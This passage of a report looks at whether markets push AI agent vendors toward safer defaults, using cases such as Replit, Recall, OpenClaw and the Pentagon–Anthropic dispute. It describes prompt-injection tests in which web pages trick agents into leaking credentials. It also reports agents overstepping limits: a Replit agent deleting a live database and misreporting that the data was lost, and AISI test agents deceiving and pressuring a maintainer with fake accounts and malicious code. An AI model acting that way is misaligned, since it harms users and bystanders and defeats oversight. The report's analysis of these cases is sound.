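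As an alternative, Gartner suggested assessing the AI services behind a browser and deciding whether their security was good enough. In TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*, Will Tran, head of research at the security company Spin.AI, said this would be "extremely challenging" because vendors do not let customers audit the inner workings of their models. Tran is probably right about the accountancy firm, but his objection is too strong for a large bank, which can test an agent's security by attacking it without seeing inside it.

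Others doubted that a ban would work. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) called it futile because employees were already using these browsers throughout their companies. Randolph Barr, security chief at Cequence Security, expected people to try them at home and then use them at work through personal devices and synchronised browser accounts. There is no good public count of the companies that followed the advice, and a count of official bans would not show how many employees obeyed them. Gartner does not appear to have withdrawn the recommendation. It said at the time that understanding the risks would take years rather than months.

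Even if employees obeyed it, a ban on all agentic browsers would be a crude way to reward safety. It spares companies the work of comparing browsers, but it treats the safest one like the most dangerous. A vendor that improved its defaults would gain nothing from a company that kept blocking them all. To win that company's business, the vendor would have to persuade the company's security staff to make an exception, and the easiest way might be to offer them more controls.

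Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Browser* (2026) cites Gartner's advice while promoting the company's own browser for businesses. The company's page *2026 Gartner Market Guide for Secure Enterprise Browsers* quotes a Gartner forecast that 25% of organisations will use at least one browser of this kind to supplement their remote access tools by 2028, up from about 10%. *10 Browser Security Vendors Making Moves In 2026* (Alspach, 2026) lists Microsoft and Google, which both make browsers with built-in agents, for their work on browser security. Companies that can buy protection separately have less reason to demand a safer basic product, while the inbox owner is unlikely to buy that extra protection.

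### A safer default or more settings?

Agent vendors already treat business customers differently from individuals, as three products show.

| Product and date | Individual customers | Business customers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, October 2025 | Could use it from launch | On the Enterprise plan, could use it only after an administrator turned it on |
| Claude Code, August to November 2026 | Auto mode became the default on 14 August | Team plans changed on the same day and other plans by November; organisations with HIPAA settings still start in Manual mode |
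| Codex, 2026 | Sandbox on, but the user can turn it off | Sandbox on, and the employer can stop staff from turning it off |

In each case, at least some businesses get protection that individuals do not. OpenAI could have left Atlas's agent off by default for individuals too. Claude Code starts organisations with health data in Manual mode, which shows that Anthropic considers that mode practical for some customers, although it no longer starts most people there. Codex has the same default for everyone, but business customers can enforce it.

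Vendors can easily set different defaults for different plans, because the product already records which plan a customer is on. They can also make money from the difference. Software companies have long charged extra for single sign-on (SSO), a practice critics call the "SSO tax". Single sign-on lets staff use one company login for many products and lets the employer cut off access to all of them at once. A vendor that sells administrator controls as part of an expensive plan has a reason not to give everyone the same protection.

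Business products are not always safer by default than consumer ones. Consumer agents tend to have built-in guardrails, while business platforms such as Zapier's and Salesforce's generally offer them as optional modules. This suits a bank with a security team that wants to write its own rules. A small company may buy the same platform and never set up the guardrails, since businesses neglect settings pages too. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built this way as a joint product of the vendor and the customer. Because the vendor cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model, each may assume the other has dealt with a risk.

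Business pressure has sometimes improved the default for everyone. After businesses complained about worms, Microsoft's 2004 security update for Windows XP gave home users the same stricter browser settings as businesses. Microsoft gained from protecting both groups, because an infected home computer could spread a worm to an office. But companies' objections to silent updates in Firefox probably delayed a safer default for home users until Mozilla gave organisations a separate version.

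Large companies have two good reasons to care about the default settings of agents they don't manage. The first is that their suppliers use agents too. Opet warned about "fourth-party" dependencies, meaning a company's reliance on its suppliers' own suppliers. JPMorgan Chase can lock down its own agents, but if a small law firm working for the bank keeps a loose default, the bank's documents are still at risk. The second is that employees use agents on their own devices, as Barr expected, and the employer's settings may not apply there.

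A large buyer could therefore protect itself better by demanding a safer default for every customer than by negotiating a setting for its own staff. But it would pay the full cost of negotiating that default and share the benefit with its competitors. Asking for a control panel to manage its own staff's settings is easier, and the vendor is happier to sell one.

Corporate buyers also want their staff to work faster. Anthropic promoted auto mode to businesses partly by reporting that it led to more code changes, and the department that wants those changes may have more influence over a purchase than the security team. Anthropic did add auto mode to its larger plans, though later than it did for individuals.

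### When the buyer wants fewer limits

The US Department of Defense objected to Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but they still barred the military from using Claude in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to accept those terms in February. In March, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

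This dispute was about what the customer may use the product for, not its default settings. The Pentagon could have chosen to have a person approve every action and still rejected Anthropic's contract, so the case is not evidence that the military wants agents to act without approval.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is better evidence that a large buyer dislikes leaving control with the vendor. In a memorandum, the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights" and feared that the company might disable its software. Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The appeals court was not reassured, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the military cannot use an old version forever.

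Any vendor that tightens a default in an update has a similar power over its customers. A buyer that shares the Pentagon's worries will want its own administrators to control the settings. Opet's letter asked, for a different reason, that customers be able to manage the controls they need to operate safely. Both demands encourage vendors to build products that large customers can configure, and the vendor's default matters much less to a customer that has its own configuration.

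The government also used powers that no corporate buyer has, since a company that dislikes a vendor's terms can only take its own business elsewhere. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Hegseth said that the department might designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, under which it could have declared the company essential to national security. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a much wider ban, in which the administration told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and told defence contractors to stop doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

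Even the Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately. Anthropic pointed out in court that the Pentagon wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported. Those companies now knew what could happen to a supplier that insisted on similar limits.

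The courts have disagreed about the designations, which Hegseth made under two laws. In August 2026 the San Francisco court struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that a company can be a supply-chain risk even if its motives are good. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the government's demands or risk being designated a threat.

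CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, but its concern follows from the majority's reasoning, which does not depend on facts specific to Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

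It is unclear how much Anthropic lost overall. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the company's claim that the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. But an April court order, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), noted some evidence that refusing the Pentagon had benefited Anthropic financially. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told staff that the public saw them as heroes and that Claude was second in the App Store. Some consumers apparently rewarded Anthropic for the limits that had led the government to punish it. They could do so because the dispute was in the news for weeks, but few would hear about a change to an approval setting.

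## Do public incidents change what vendors ship?

More people hear about an agent that deletes a customer's database than about a change to an approval setting, so a public incident puts pressure on a vendor even when buyers cannot normally judge its security. Suppose the theft from the inbox owner made the news. The vendor could patch the agent against that kind of email, add a warning about new bank accounts, or offer a strict mode in the settings. It could also change the default so that the agent always asks before paying a new account. Changing the default would best protect people who never open the settings, because the agent would still ask even if the next attacker wrote a better email.

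In the best-known cases from 2024 to 2026, vendors changed a default when the old setting had clearly caused the problem and the safer one had little downside for users. When the safer setting would have made the product less useful, they mostly patched the flaw or did nothing, and one vendor reversed a safer default within about a week.

### What a flaw costs a vendor's shareholders

*An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (Telang and Wattal, 2007) tested whether investors punish vendors for insecure software. It used 147 announcements of flaws in the products of 18 listed companies between 1999 and 2004. Share prices move for many reasons, so the study compared each company's return with the return its shares would normally have had, given the market's movement. For example, a share that usually moves 1.2% when the market moves 1%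 should gain 1.2% if the market rises 1% on the day of an announcement. If it gains only 0.6%, the 0.6% shortfall is the estimated cost of the announcement.

Vendors lost an average of about 0.6% of their market value, or $860 million, per announcement. These figures imply a typical company value of about $143 billion, so the dollar amount mostly reflects very large vendors such as Microsoft. The percentage loss was larger for small vendors and those in competitive markets. It was also larger when the flaw was severe or the vendor had no patch ready.

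Competition may have had an effect because investors expected customers to leave more readily when a vendor had more rivals. The loss from a missing patch gives vendors a reason to fix flaws before they become public, and Arora and colleagues found that disclosure speeds up patching. But a vendor can avoid much of this loss by patching each flaw promptly, without changing the default that made the flaws dangerous.

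Later research on security incidents more broadly suggests that the losses are real but small. *The impact of information security events to the stock market* (Spanos and Angelis, 2016) reviewed 45 studies, about three quarters of which found a statistically significant effect on share prices. *Much Ado about Nothing* (Richardson, Smith and Watson, 2019) found that the share prices of companies that had suffered data breaches fell by less than 0.3% on average. Apart from a few catastrophic cases, the gap between these companies and similar ones closed within days. The comparison with software vendors is loose, because losing customers' data is different from selling flawed software.

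Agent vendors probably feel even less of this pressure, because start-ups have no daily share price and an agentic browser makes up a tiny part of Google's or Microsoft's value.

### Recall became opt-in before anyone could buy it

In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a feature for a new line of Windows PCs. Recall would save a picture of the screen every few seconds so users could search for anything they had seen. Recall took no actions, so it was not an agent, but it would have gathered a user's messages, documents and bank pages in one place. Microsoft planned to turn Recall on by default.

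Researchers who tried early copies of Microsoft's Recall soon showed that malicious software on the PC could read and copy its whole record. The story spread well beyond the technology press, and Britain's data protection regulator asked Microsoft for an explanation. On 7 June, 18 days after the announcement, Microsoft said that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. It also promised to encrypt the record and require a face, fingerprint or PIN to open it. Microsoft then postponed the launch, and when it released Recall widely in April 2025, the feature was still off by default.

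Nobody had lost any data, and Microsoft hadn't released the product, so no users could leave it. Microsoft may have worried more about governments than consumers. In April 2024 a US government review board had called the company's security culture inadequate after hackers read officials' email, and its president was due to testify to Congress on 13 June. As in 2002, Microsoft had to protect trust in all its products, not just the one at fault.

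The change was also easy to make, because nobody relied on Recall yet. It did not satisfy the messaging app Signal or the browser maker Brave, which both began blocking Recall from capturing their windows by default in 2025.

### Replit separated its databases in three days

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software from requests in ordinary language. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, a community for software companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing and, according to SaaStr, had repeated the warning eleven times in capital letters. The agent said the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it.

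Replit's default setup was as much to blame as the agent's failure to follow instructions. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit used one database for previews, testing and the live app, so an agent meant only to experiment could destroy live data. Lemkin had not realised this.

Lemkin posted about the deletion on X on 18 July, and the national and technology press reported it. Two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, offered a refund and said that the company was separating development and production databases. On 21 July Replit launched the separation in beta for new apps, with existing apps to follow, according to Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), which condenses company blogs. By default, the agent could now work only on the development database.

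However, Replit had announced this change two months before the incident. Plushcap dates the company's post, *Replit: The Safest Place for Vibe Coding*, to 15 May, and its summary says that Replit was introducing the separation along with other protections. Soto (2025), in *Replit App History*, linked to the post on 21 May while describing one of those protections, which lets users restore an app's code and data together. Replit had therefore anticipated the problem but had not yet turned the separation on, although Runtime's *The dark side of the AI coding boom* found it unclear how the company had failed to anticipate it. Lemkin's posts probably brought the launch forward, perhaps by only a few weeks.

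The company's other responses were weaker. It gave the agent access to documentation about backups, which should stop it from wrongly telling users that their data is gone. It also promised a planning mode in which the agent can discuss an app but not change it. Users have to choose that mode, and SaaStr doubted that it would actually prevent changes.

Familiarity was enough to keep Lemkin using Replit a few days after it deleted Lemkin's database. In a post quoted by SFist (2025), Lemkin, who had just tried a rival, disclaimed any loyalty to the company and gave "I Know It" as the first reason for staying. According to SaaStr, Lemkin went on to build more than ten apps with AI agents such as Replit's, and people have used those apps over 750,000 times.

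Other customers do not seem to have left in large numbers either. Asplund estimates in *Replit at $253M ARR growing 2,352% YoY* that Replit's annualised revenue rose from $106 million in July 2025 to $253 million in October. SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Replit closes $400M round at $9B valuation* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $9 billion in March 2026, three times its valuation in the previous round. Replit might have grown even faster without the incident, but it did not need to lose large numbers of customers before it acted.

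### OpenClaw kept one safer default and dropped another

OpenClaw is free, and its users run it on their own computers or rented servers. In early 2026, some of them put it on public servers without a password. According to the unofficial site SecureMolt's *OpenClaw*, this exposed their full conversation histories and let strangers run commands and send messages in their names. Around the same time, the security company DepthFirst found a flaw that let a malicious web page take over a user's agent after one click. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* warned that even copies not exposed to the internet were vulnerable. By 12 February, the business press was covering the agent's problems, with Goldman's (2026) *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* reporting security experts' warnings.

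OpenClaw's developers dealt with both problems in version 2026.1.29. They patched the flaw shortly before it became public on 3 February and removed the option to run the agent without authentication. Removing the option goes further than a safer default, because users can't switch back. It caused a small inconvenience for anyone without a password or access token, who had to set one up before upgrading.

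In March the developers tried a more ambitious change. According to the release notes *npm openclaw 2026.3.2*, new local installations would start with only messaging tools, so a new user who wanted the agent to edit files or run commands had to turn on those abilities. The same release also turned on a feature for routing work to other agents, so not every change made the defaults stricter.

The messaging default protected new users from a much wider range of mistakes and attacks than a password could, but it also removed much of what had attracted them. CoClaw (2026), an unofficial site, wrote on 6 March that OpenClaw had promoted itself as an agent that acts, and that a fresh installation no longer felt like one. Within about a week of the release, the developers had made the coding tools the default again for new local installations. In the code change, OpenClaw's *fix*, they treated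 the restricted start as a fault.

The project charges no subscription, so lost revenue does not explain the reversal. A more likely reason is that new users would think the agent was broken if they asked it to edit a file and it didn't. Commercial vendors have the same problem, and they also lose a sale when a trial user is disappointed.

At the end of March, OpenClaw began blocking plug-ins by default if a scan found dangerous code in them, according to *npm openclaw 2026.3.31-beta.1*. Users can override the block. Most people never see the block, so it does not make the agent feel less capable.

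OpenClaw's users host it themselves, so nobody can count them reliably. The Data Transfer Initiative describes people giving it their files and passwords, which does not suggest that the bad publicity deterred many users.

### Six tools leaked data and one vendor fixed it

LayerX, which sells browser security, tested six agentic browsers and extensions: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Anthropic's Claude extension, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. A malicious web page got all six to copy a user's login credentials and send them to an attacker. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that none of the agents recognised this as a violation of its rules. The credentials were in a harmless test file, and there was no known victim.

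Horne (2026) reported in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* that LayerX had told the vendors about the problem between October 2025 and January 2026. By the time the results became public in June, OpenAI had fixed it in Atlas. Anthropic had tried to fix it, but LayerX said the patch failed. Perplexity had closed the report without changing anything, and the three smaller vendors had not replied.

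By LayerX's account, five of the six products were therefore still vulnerable about five months or more after their vendors learned of the flaw. In Jo's data on conventional browsers, which cover only patched flaws, the average wait for a patch was 100 days. LayerX benefits commercially when agentic browsers look unsafe, but that would not explain why it credited OpenAI with a fix.

LayerX demonstrated a theft from start to finish, which may have helped get OpenAI's attention. OpenAI had declined Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report because it lacked a complete attack. Perplexity also received LayerX's demonstration and did nothing, even though Brave had already publicly embarrassed it over Comet in 2025.

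Besides patches, LayerX wanted agents to get the user's confirmation before reading from any account the user is logged in to, and users to be able to limit what an agent can access. Neither Mascellino nor Horne reports that a vendor adopted these changes. Requiring confirmation would be a safer default, but it would interrupt some of an agentic browser's most useful tasks, such as answering email or checking an order.

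The story mostly reached people who follow technology, and there are no public figures on whether any of them stopped using the products. Horne was in no hurry to start using one. Android Authority ran a poll alongside Horne's article asking readers for their biggest concern about AI handling actions in apps. Of 890 votes, 42% went to privacy, 36% to reliability and mistakes, and 15% to security. Readers chose whether to vote, and the categories overlap, since a stolen password is also a loss of privacy. Still, a deleted database may be easier to picture than a hijacked browser, which would help explain why Replit's mistake got more attention.

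### Flaws in products that nobody named

In January 2026 the security consultancy Trail of Bits published *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, which describes attacks on several agentic browsers. The attacks could make an agent repeat false information to its user or leak data from other websites where the user was logged in, among other harms. Trail of Bits did not name the products because the affected vendors declined coordinated disclosure and because it believed the weaknesses affected agentic browsers broadly.

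The vendors therefore faced very little pressure. Journalists had no victim to interview and no company to ask for comment. Customers of these browsers could not know they had reason to switch, and rivals could not advertise that their own products had passed the same test. Outsiders also cannot check whether the vendors have since fixed anything.

Trail of Bits also found that many agentic browsers run on versions of Chromium, the open-source code underneath Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security patches. Updating takes the vendor some engineering time but takes almost nothing away from users, as Chrome's silent updates showed. These vendors were neglecting even this easy protection, and the users they put at risk couldn't tell.

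Trail of Bits' main recommendation is to extend the same-origin policy to agents. An agent that had read content from one site could then send requests only to that site, and one that had read content from several could send none. This would stop it from comparing prices at two shops. In the short term, Trail of Bits suggests running the agent's tools in a separate browser that has none of the user's logins, so a hostile page could not make the agent open the user's email. It concedes that this would remove much of the convenience that attracts people to these products, and that asking users to log in again would add friction. With either change, a vendor would make its product noticeably less convenient in daily use to fix a security flaw its customers have never heard of.

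### Which incidents lead to a safer default?

The table lists OpenClaw twice because its two changes of default had such different outcomes.

| Incident | Known victims | What the safer default costs users | Strongest known response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 2024 | None | A feature nobody relied on yet | Changed default, 18 days after the announcement |
| Replit, 2025 | One prominent customer | Almost nothing | Changed default, 3 days after the customer's post |
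| OpenClaw without a password, 2026 | Owners of exposed copies | A little time during setup | Unsafe option removed |
| OpenClaw's broad tools, 2026 | No single victim behind the change | Much of what people installed it for | Changed default, reversed within about a week |
| LayerX's test, 2026 | None | Interruptions in logged-in accounts | One working patch among six products |
| Trail of Bits' tests, 2026 | None | Tasks that span several sites or use existing logins | None known |

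How much a change inconvenienced users is a better predictor of whether it lasted than publicity or harm. Microsoft changed Recall although no one had been harmed. OpenClaw gave new users broad powers again despite plenty of bad publicity.

Vendors also seem more likely to change a default setting after an incident if people can blame the setting. It is easy to understand that testing and live data should not share a database, or that an agent on a public server needs a password. In LayerX's test, the obvious fault was that the model was easily fooled, so a vendor could retrain the model and say that it had dealt with the problem. The theft depended just as much on the agent's access to every logged-in account, but that access is also why people use these products.

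A known victim and a famous name probably affect how quickly a vendor responds more than what it does. Replit acted over a weekend, while most of the vendors that LayerX contacted privately had done nothing effective months later. Customers can rarely put pressure on a vendor unless its product is named, though OpenAI may have fixed Atlas before LayerX named it publicly.

Six cases are too few to show whether public incidents change what vendors ship, and they are not a random sample. Replit's incident became famous partly because its chief executive responded, which gave reporters more to cover. An incident that the vendor ignores may get one article or none, so well-known cases make vendors look more responsive than they are. A fairer test would start from a collection such as the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* and count how many led to a changed default.

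Replit's two months of planning also weaken the case that incidents cause safer defaults, because the company had decided what to build before its incident. Microsoft had likewise announced its main browser protections months before the Download.Ject attack in 2004.

The quick changes all relied on work that was already done or well under way. Replit was already separating its databases, OpenClaw already supported passwords, and Microsoft already had a way to unlock a PC with a face or fingerprint. An incident can get a vendor to turn on a protection it already has, but building a new one can take years. Mozilla needed at least eight years to match Chrome's sandbox. A vendor that has no protection ready when its agent causes a public incident will probably be able to offer only a patch or a warning.

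## What happens when the harm falls on someone who is not the customer?

If an agent deletes a customer's database, the customer can complain, demand a refund or leave. But agents can also harm people who never chose them, such as the people they email and the owners of the websites they visit. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction.

Better information and easier switching do little for people who are not customers, because neither changes what the buyer stands to lose. Vendors do ship some safeguards that mainly protect outsiders. The laws that could make vendors do more are only starting to apply, and they do not cover some of the most likely harms.

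### Why a well-informed buyer turns down the safeguard

Suppose an attacker hijacks the inbox owner's agent and makes it send a fake invoice to everyone in the address book. The vendor could prevent this with an approval prompt whenever the agent tries to email many people at once. Say the prompt costs the owner $2 a month in time, and each month it saves the owner $1 in expected losses and the people in the address book $10.

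The safeguard costs the owner $2 and is worth $11 in total, but only $1 of that benefit goes to the owner. Turning it on would make everyone together $9 better off but leave the owner, who chooses the agent, $1 worse off. A vendor that turned it on would have to charge $1 less than a rival that left it off. Publishing accurate test results wouldn't help, because owners would learn that they gain only $1 from the safeguard. It might even make things worse, since an owner who overestimated the danger might otherwise have put up with the prompt.

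The people in the address book would gladly pay the owner a total of $2 for protection worth $10, but they would first have to find out which agent the owner uses, contact each other and agree on who pays. Some owners would accept the prompt out of consideration for others, but a vendor can't count on that.

Now suppose the vendor has to compensate the victims, so leaving the safeguard off costs it $10 a month per customer. A rival with the safeguard avoids that cost and can charge up to $10 less for a product that customers value only $1 less, so competition now favours the safer default.

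The vendor doesn't need to bear all of the harm for this to work. In this example, anything over a tenth is enough, because a tenth is $1, which together with the owner's own $1 equals the $2 cost. But if victims can trace only one loss in 20 to the agent, the vendor expects to pay 50 cents, and competition still favors the looser default. Tsoy's more hopeful result about competing firms also depends on the firms bearing the cost of their accidents.

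Infected computers created the same problem in the browser era. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson observed that people who would spend $100 on antivirus software to protect their own computers were unlikely to spend even $1 to stop those computers attacking Amazon or Microsoft. In 2003, the SoBig worm turned infected computers into relays for spam, which mostly bothered the people who received it. The Blaster worm used infected computers in an attempt to knock Microsoft's update site offline. Some of the harm therefore fell on Microsoft, which gave it an extra reason to turn on the Windows firewall by default in 2004.

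### Agents that pass for people

One safeguard for outsiders is telling them that they are dealing with an agent. Someone who receives an email may want to know that no human checked it, and a website may want to limit automated visitors. The customer gains little from this disclosure, and loses if people ignore the email or the website blocks the agent.

Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents in their Index had no documented default of disclosing that they are AI. Business platforms generally left it to the customer to tell people they were dealing with AI. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required AI systems that deal directly with people to disclose that they are AI unless it is obvious, but this duty does not extend to websites.

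Browsers identify themselves to each website with a short label. Six of the 30 agents used labels like Chrome's and connected from home or local internet addresses, so their visits looked like those of ordinary people. Only seven published stable labels and address ranges that a website could check. ChatGPT Agent was the only one to sign its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from.

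A signature could help OpenAI's customers if websites start admitting only agents they can verify. Until then, it mainly makes the agent easier to block. Browser Use, another vendor, instead advertises that its agent gets around anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

Perplexity argues that an agent fetching a page for a user works just like a human assistant, so it need not obey robots.txt, a file that asks automated visitors to stay away from parts of a site. This is a reasonable argument for letting the agent read pages its user may read, but a poor one for hiding that the visitor is an agent. According to Staufer and colleagues, Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet did not identify itself. Few small websites could make a similar threat.

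### The AI Security Institute's July test

In one well-documented case, the agents were working for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests how well new models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on challenges in simulated networks. Its *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

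In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The test conditions were unusually permissive, and AISI says they do not reflect how the public gets the models. AISI allowed internet access and turned off the vendors' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities. It did not specifically tell the agents to avoid deceiving people, and mistakes in some of the instructions made the challenge harder.

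AISI benefited from the loose settings, while people outside the test bore much of the risk and did much of the work of containing it. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public opened a suspicious file in an isolated environment. AISI admits that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on human vigilance. It now requires staff to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default. AISI made this change without pressure from a competitor, but as a public body it has to answer for harm to the public in a way that most customers don't.

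*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reports AISI's tests of eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rate was much lower for Anthropic's later models, at 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

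The newer Anthropic models may be safer, or just better at recognising a test. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested, but its successors did so much more often. Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated.

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day as AISI's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and replayed the incident without real internet access. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points, but in 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was well under way, Mythos 5 stopped by itself in 2% of replays.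 Newer models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better training may explain part of the improvement, but that AISI cannot rule out awareness of being tested. Anthropic also paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Fewer outside tests reduce the risk to bystanders during testing but also give the public less independent evidence about the models.

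Anthropic said that the safeguards on Fable 5, its general-release model, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. Vendors ship such filters even though they mostly protect people who are not customers. Concern for reputation, fear of regulation and the convictions of the people in charge may all contribute. The simple $2 example leaves out these motives, so it underestimates how much vendors will do for strangers.

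Agents have caused trouble for bystanders in other settings too. Anthropic reports that an OpenClaw agent, outside any test, published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents in another organisation's evaluation probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated its staff, but accessed no private data.

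Victims may not discover the harm on their own. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into outside companies' systems during tests that were meant to be offline. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, which dated from January, until August.

### How strong is the case for a market failure?

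The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a market failure involving harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Harm from agents can be all three. If a fake invoice costs each of 300 people $10, none of them will hire a lawyer. A thief may wait a year before using a stolen tax return. When an agent looks like an ordinary Chrome user, the website has little evidence of which product caused the damage, so the lack of identification also protects vendors from claims.

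This part of the argument is strong. It follows from basic economics, and worms and spam showed the same pattern for years.

The claim that competition favours speed over safety has weaker support. Bengio and colleagues review existing research, with guidance from more than 100 experts, but run no new experiments. Their subject is general-purpose AI, so applying the claim to approval prompts and sandboxes is an extrapolation. The race experiment that linked unsafe choices to falling behind used a simplified game, and much of the danger in Gan's model comes from its assumptions.

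Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing serious risks in 2025, so competition has not stopped them from making public commitments. But most risk management is still voluntary, so a company can weaken its commitments when a rival gets ahead.

### What could move the cost back to vendors

Three legal routes could make vendors bear more of the harm to outsiders.

| Route | Status in early December 2026 | Reach over agents | Main gap |
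|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Software, including AI and its updates | No compensation for purely financial losses |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties began in September 2026; secure defaults become mandatory on 11 December 2027 | Installed agents and browsers, with the vendor's cloud services they depend on | Agents used only through a website are mostly outside it |
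| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation | Evidence gathering | Unfair or deceptive practices by Anthropic, OpenAI and others | No new rule unless the agency acts further |

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for damage from a defective product even if the victim cannot prove negligence. Under the EU Product Liability Directive, any injured person can claim, whether or not they bought the product. A vendor cannot exclude this liability by contract, although it can agree with its business customers on which of them will bear many losses.

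The directive covers injury, damage to private property, and the destruction of private data. Someone could claim if a stranger's agent wiped their family photographs, but not if they paid a fake invoice, because they would have lost only money. For the invoice, they would have to rely on national law, which may require proof of negligence. The directive also exempts free open-source software developed outside commercial activity, so it may not cover OpenClaw.

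American liability law varies by state, and courts often refuse to compensate third parties for purely financial losses caused by negligence. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but victims still have to prove their case.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to come with a "secure by default configuration", unless a business customer agrees otherwise for a product made specially for it. Products must also minimise their negative effects on services provided by other devices and networks, which covers the harm an infected computer does to others. Regulators will be able to fine a vendor up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

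Comet and Codex probably fall under the Act because users install them. But the Act doesn't list the actions that need approval, so a vendor could argue that an automated check makes a permissive setting secure. Because the Act is a cybersecurity law, it also fits an agent hijacked by an attacker better than one that harms a stranger while pursuing its user's task, as Mythos 5 tried to do.

The two EU laws reinforce each other. If an agent violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, a court must presume that the product was defective unless the vendor shows otherwise. An unsafe default that violates such a requirement could therefore make some claims much easier to win.

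In the United States, the FTC can act against unfair and deceptive practices. At the end of September, Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026) reported on the agency's investigation of the two companies. On 14 October the FTC sent both companies demands for documents, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC is using these demands to gather evidence for a possible lawsuit, and they don't establish that either company broke the law.

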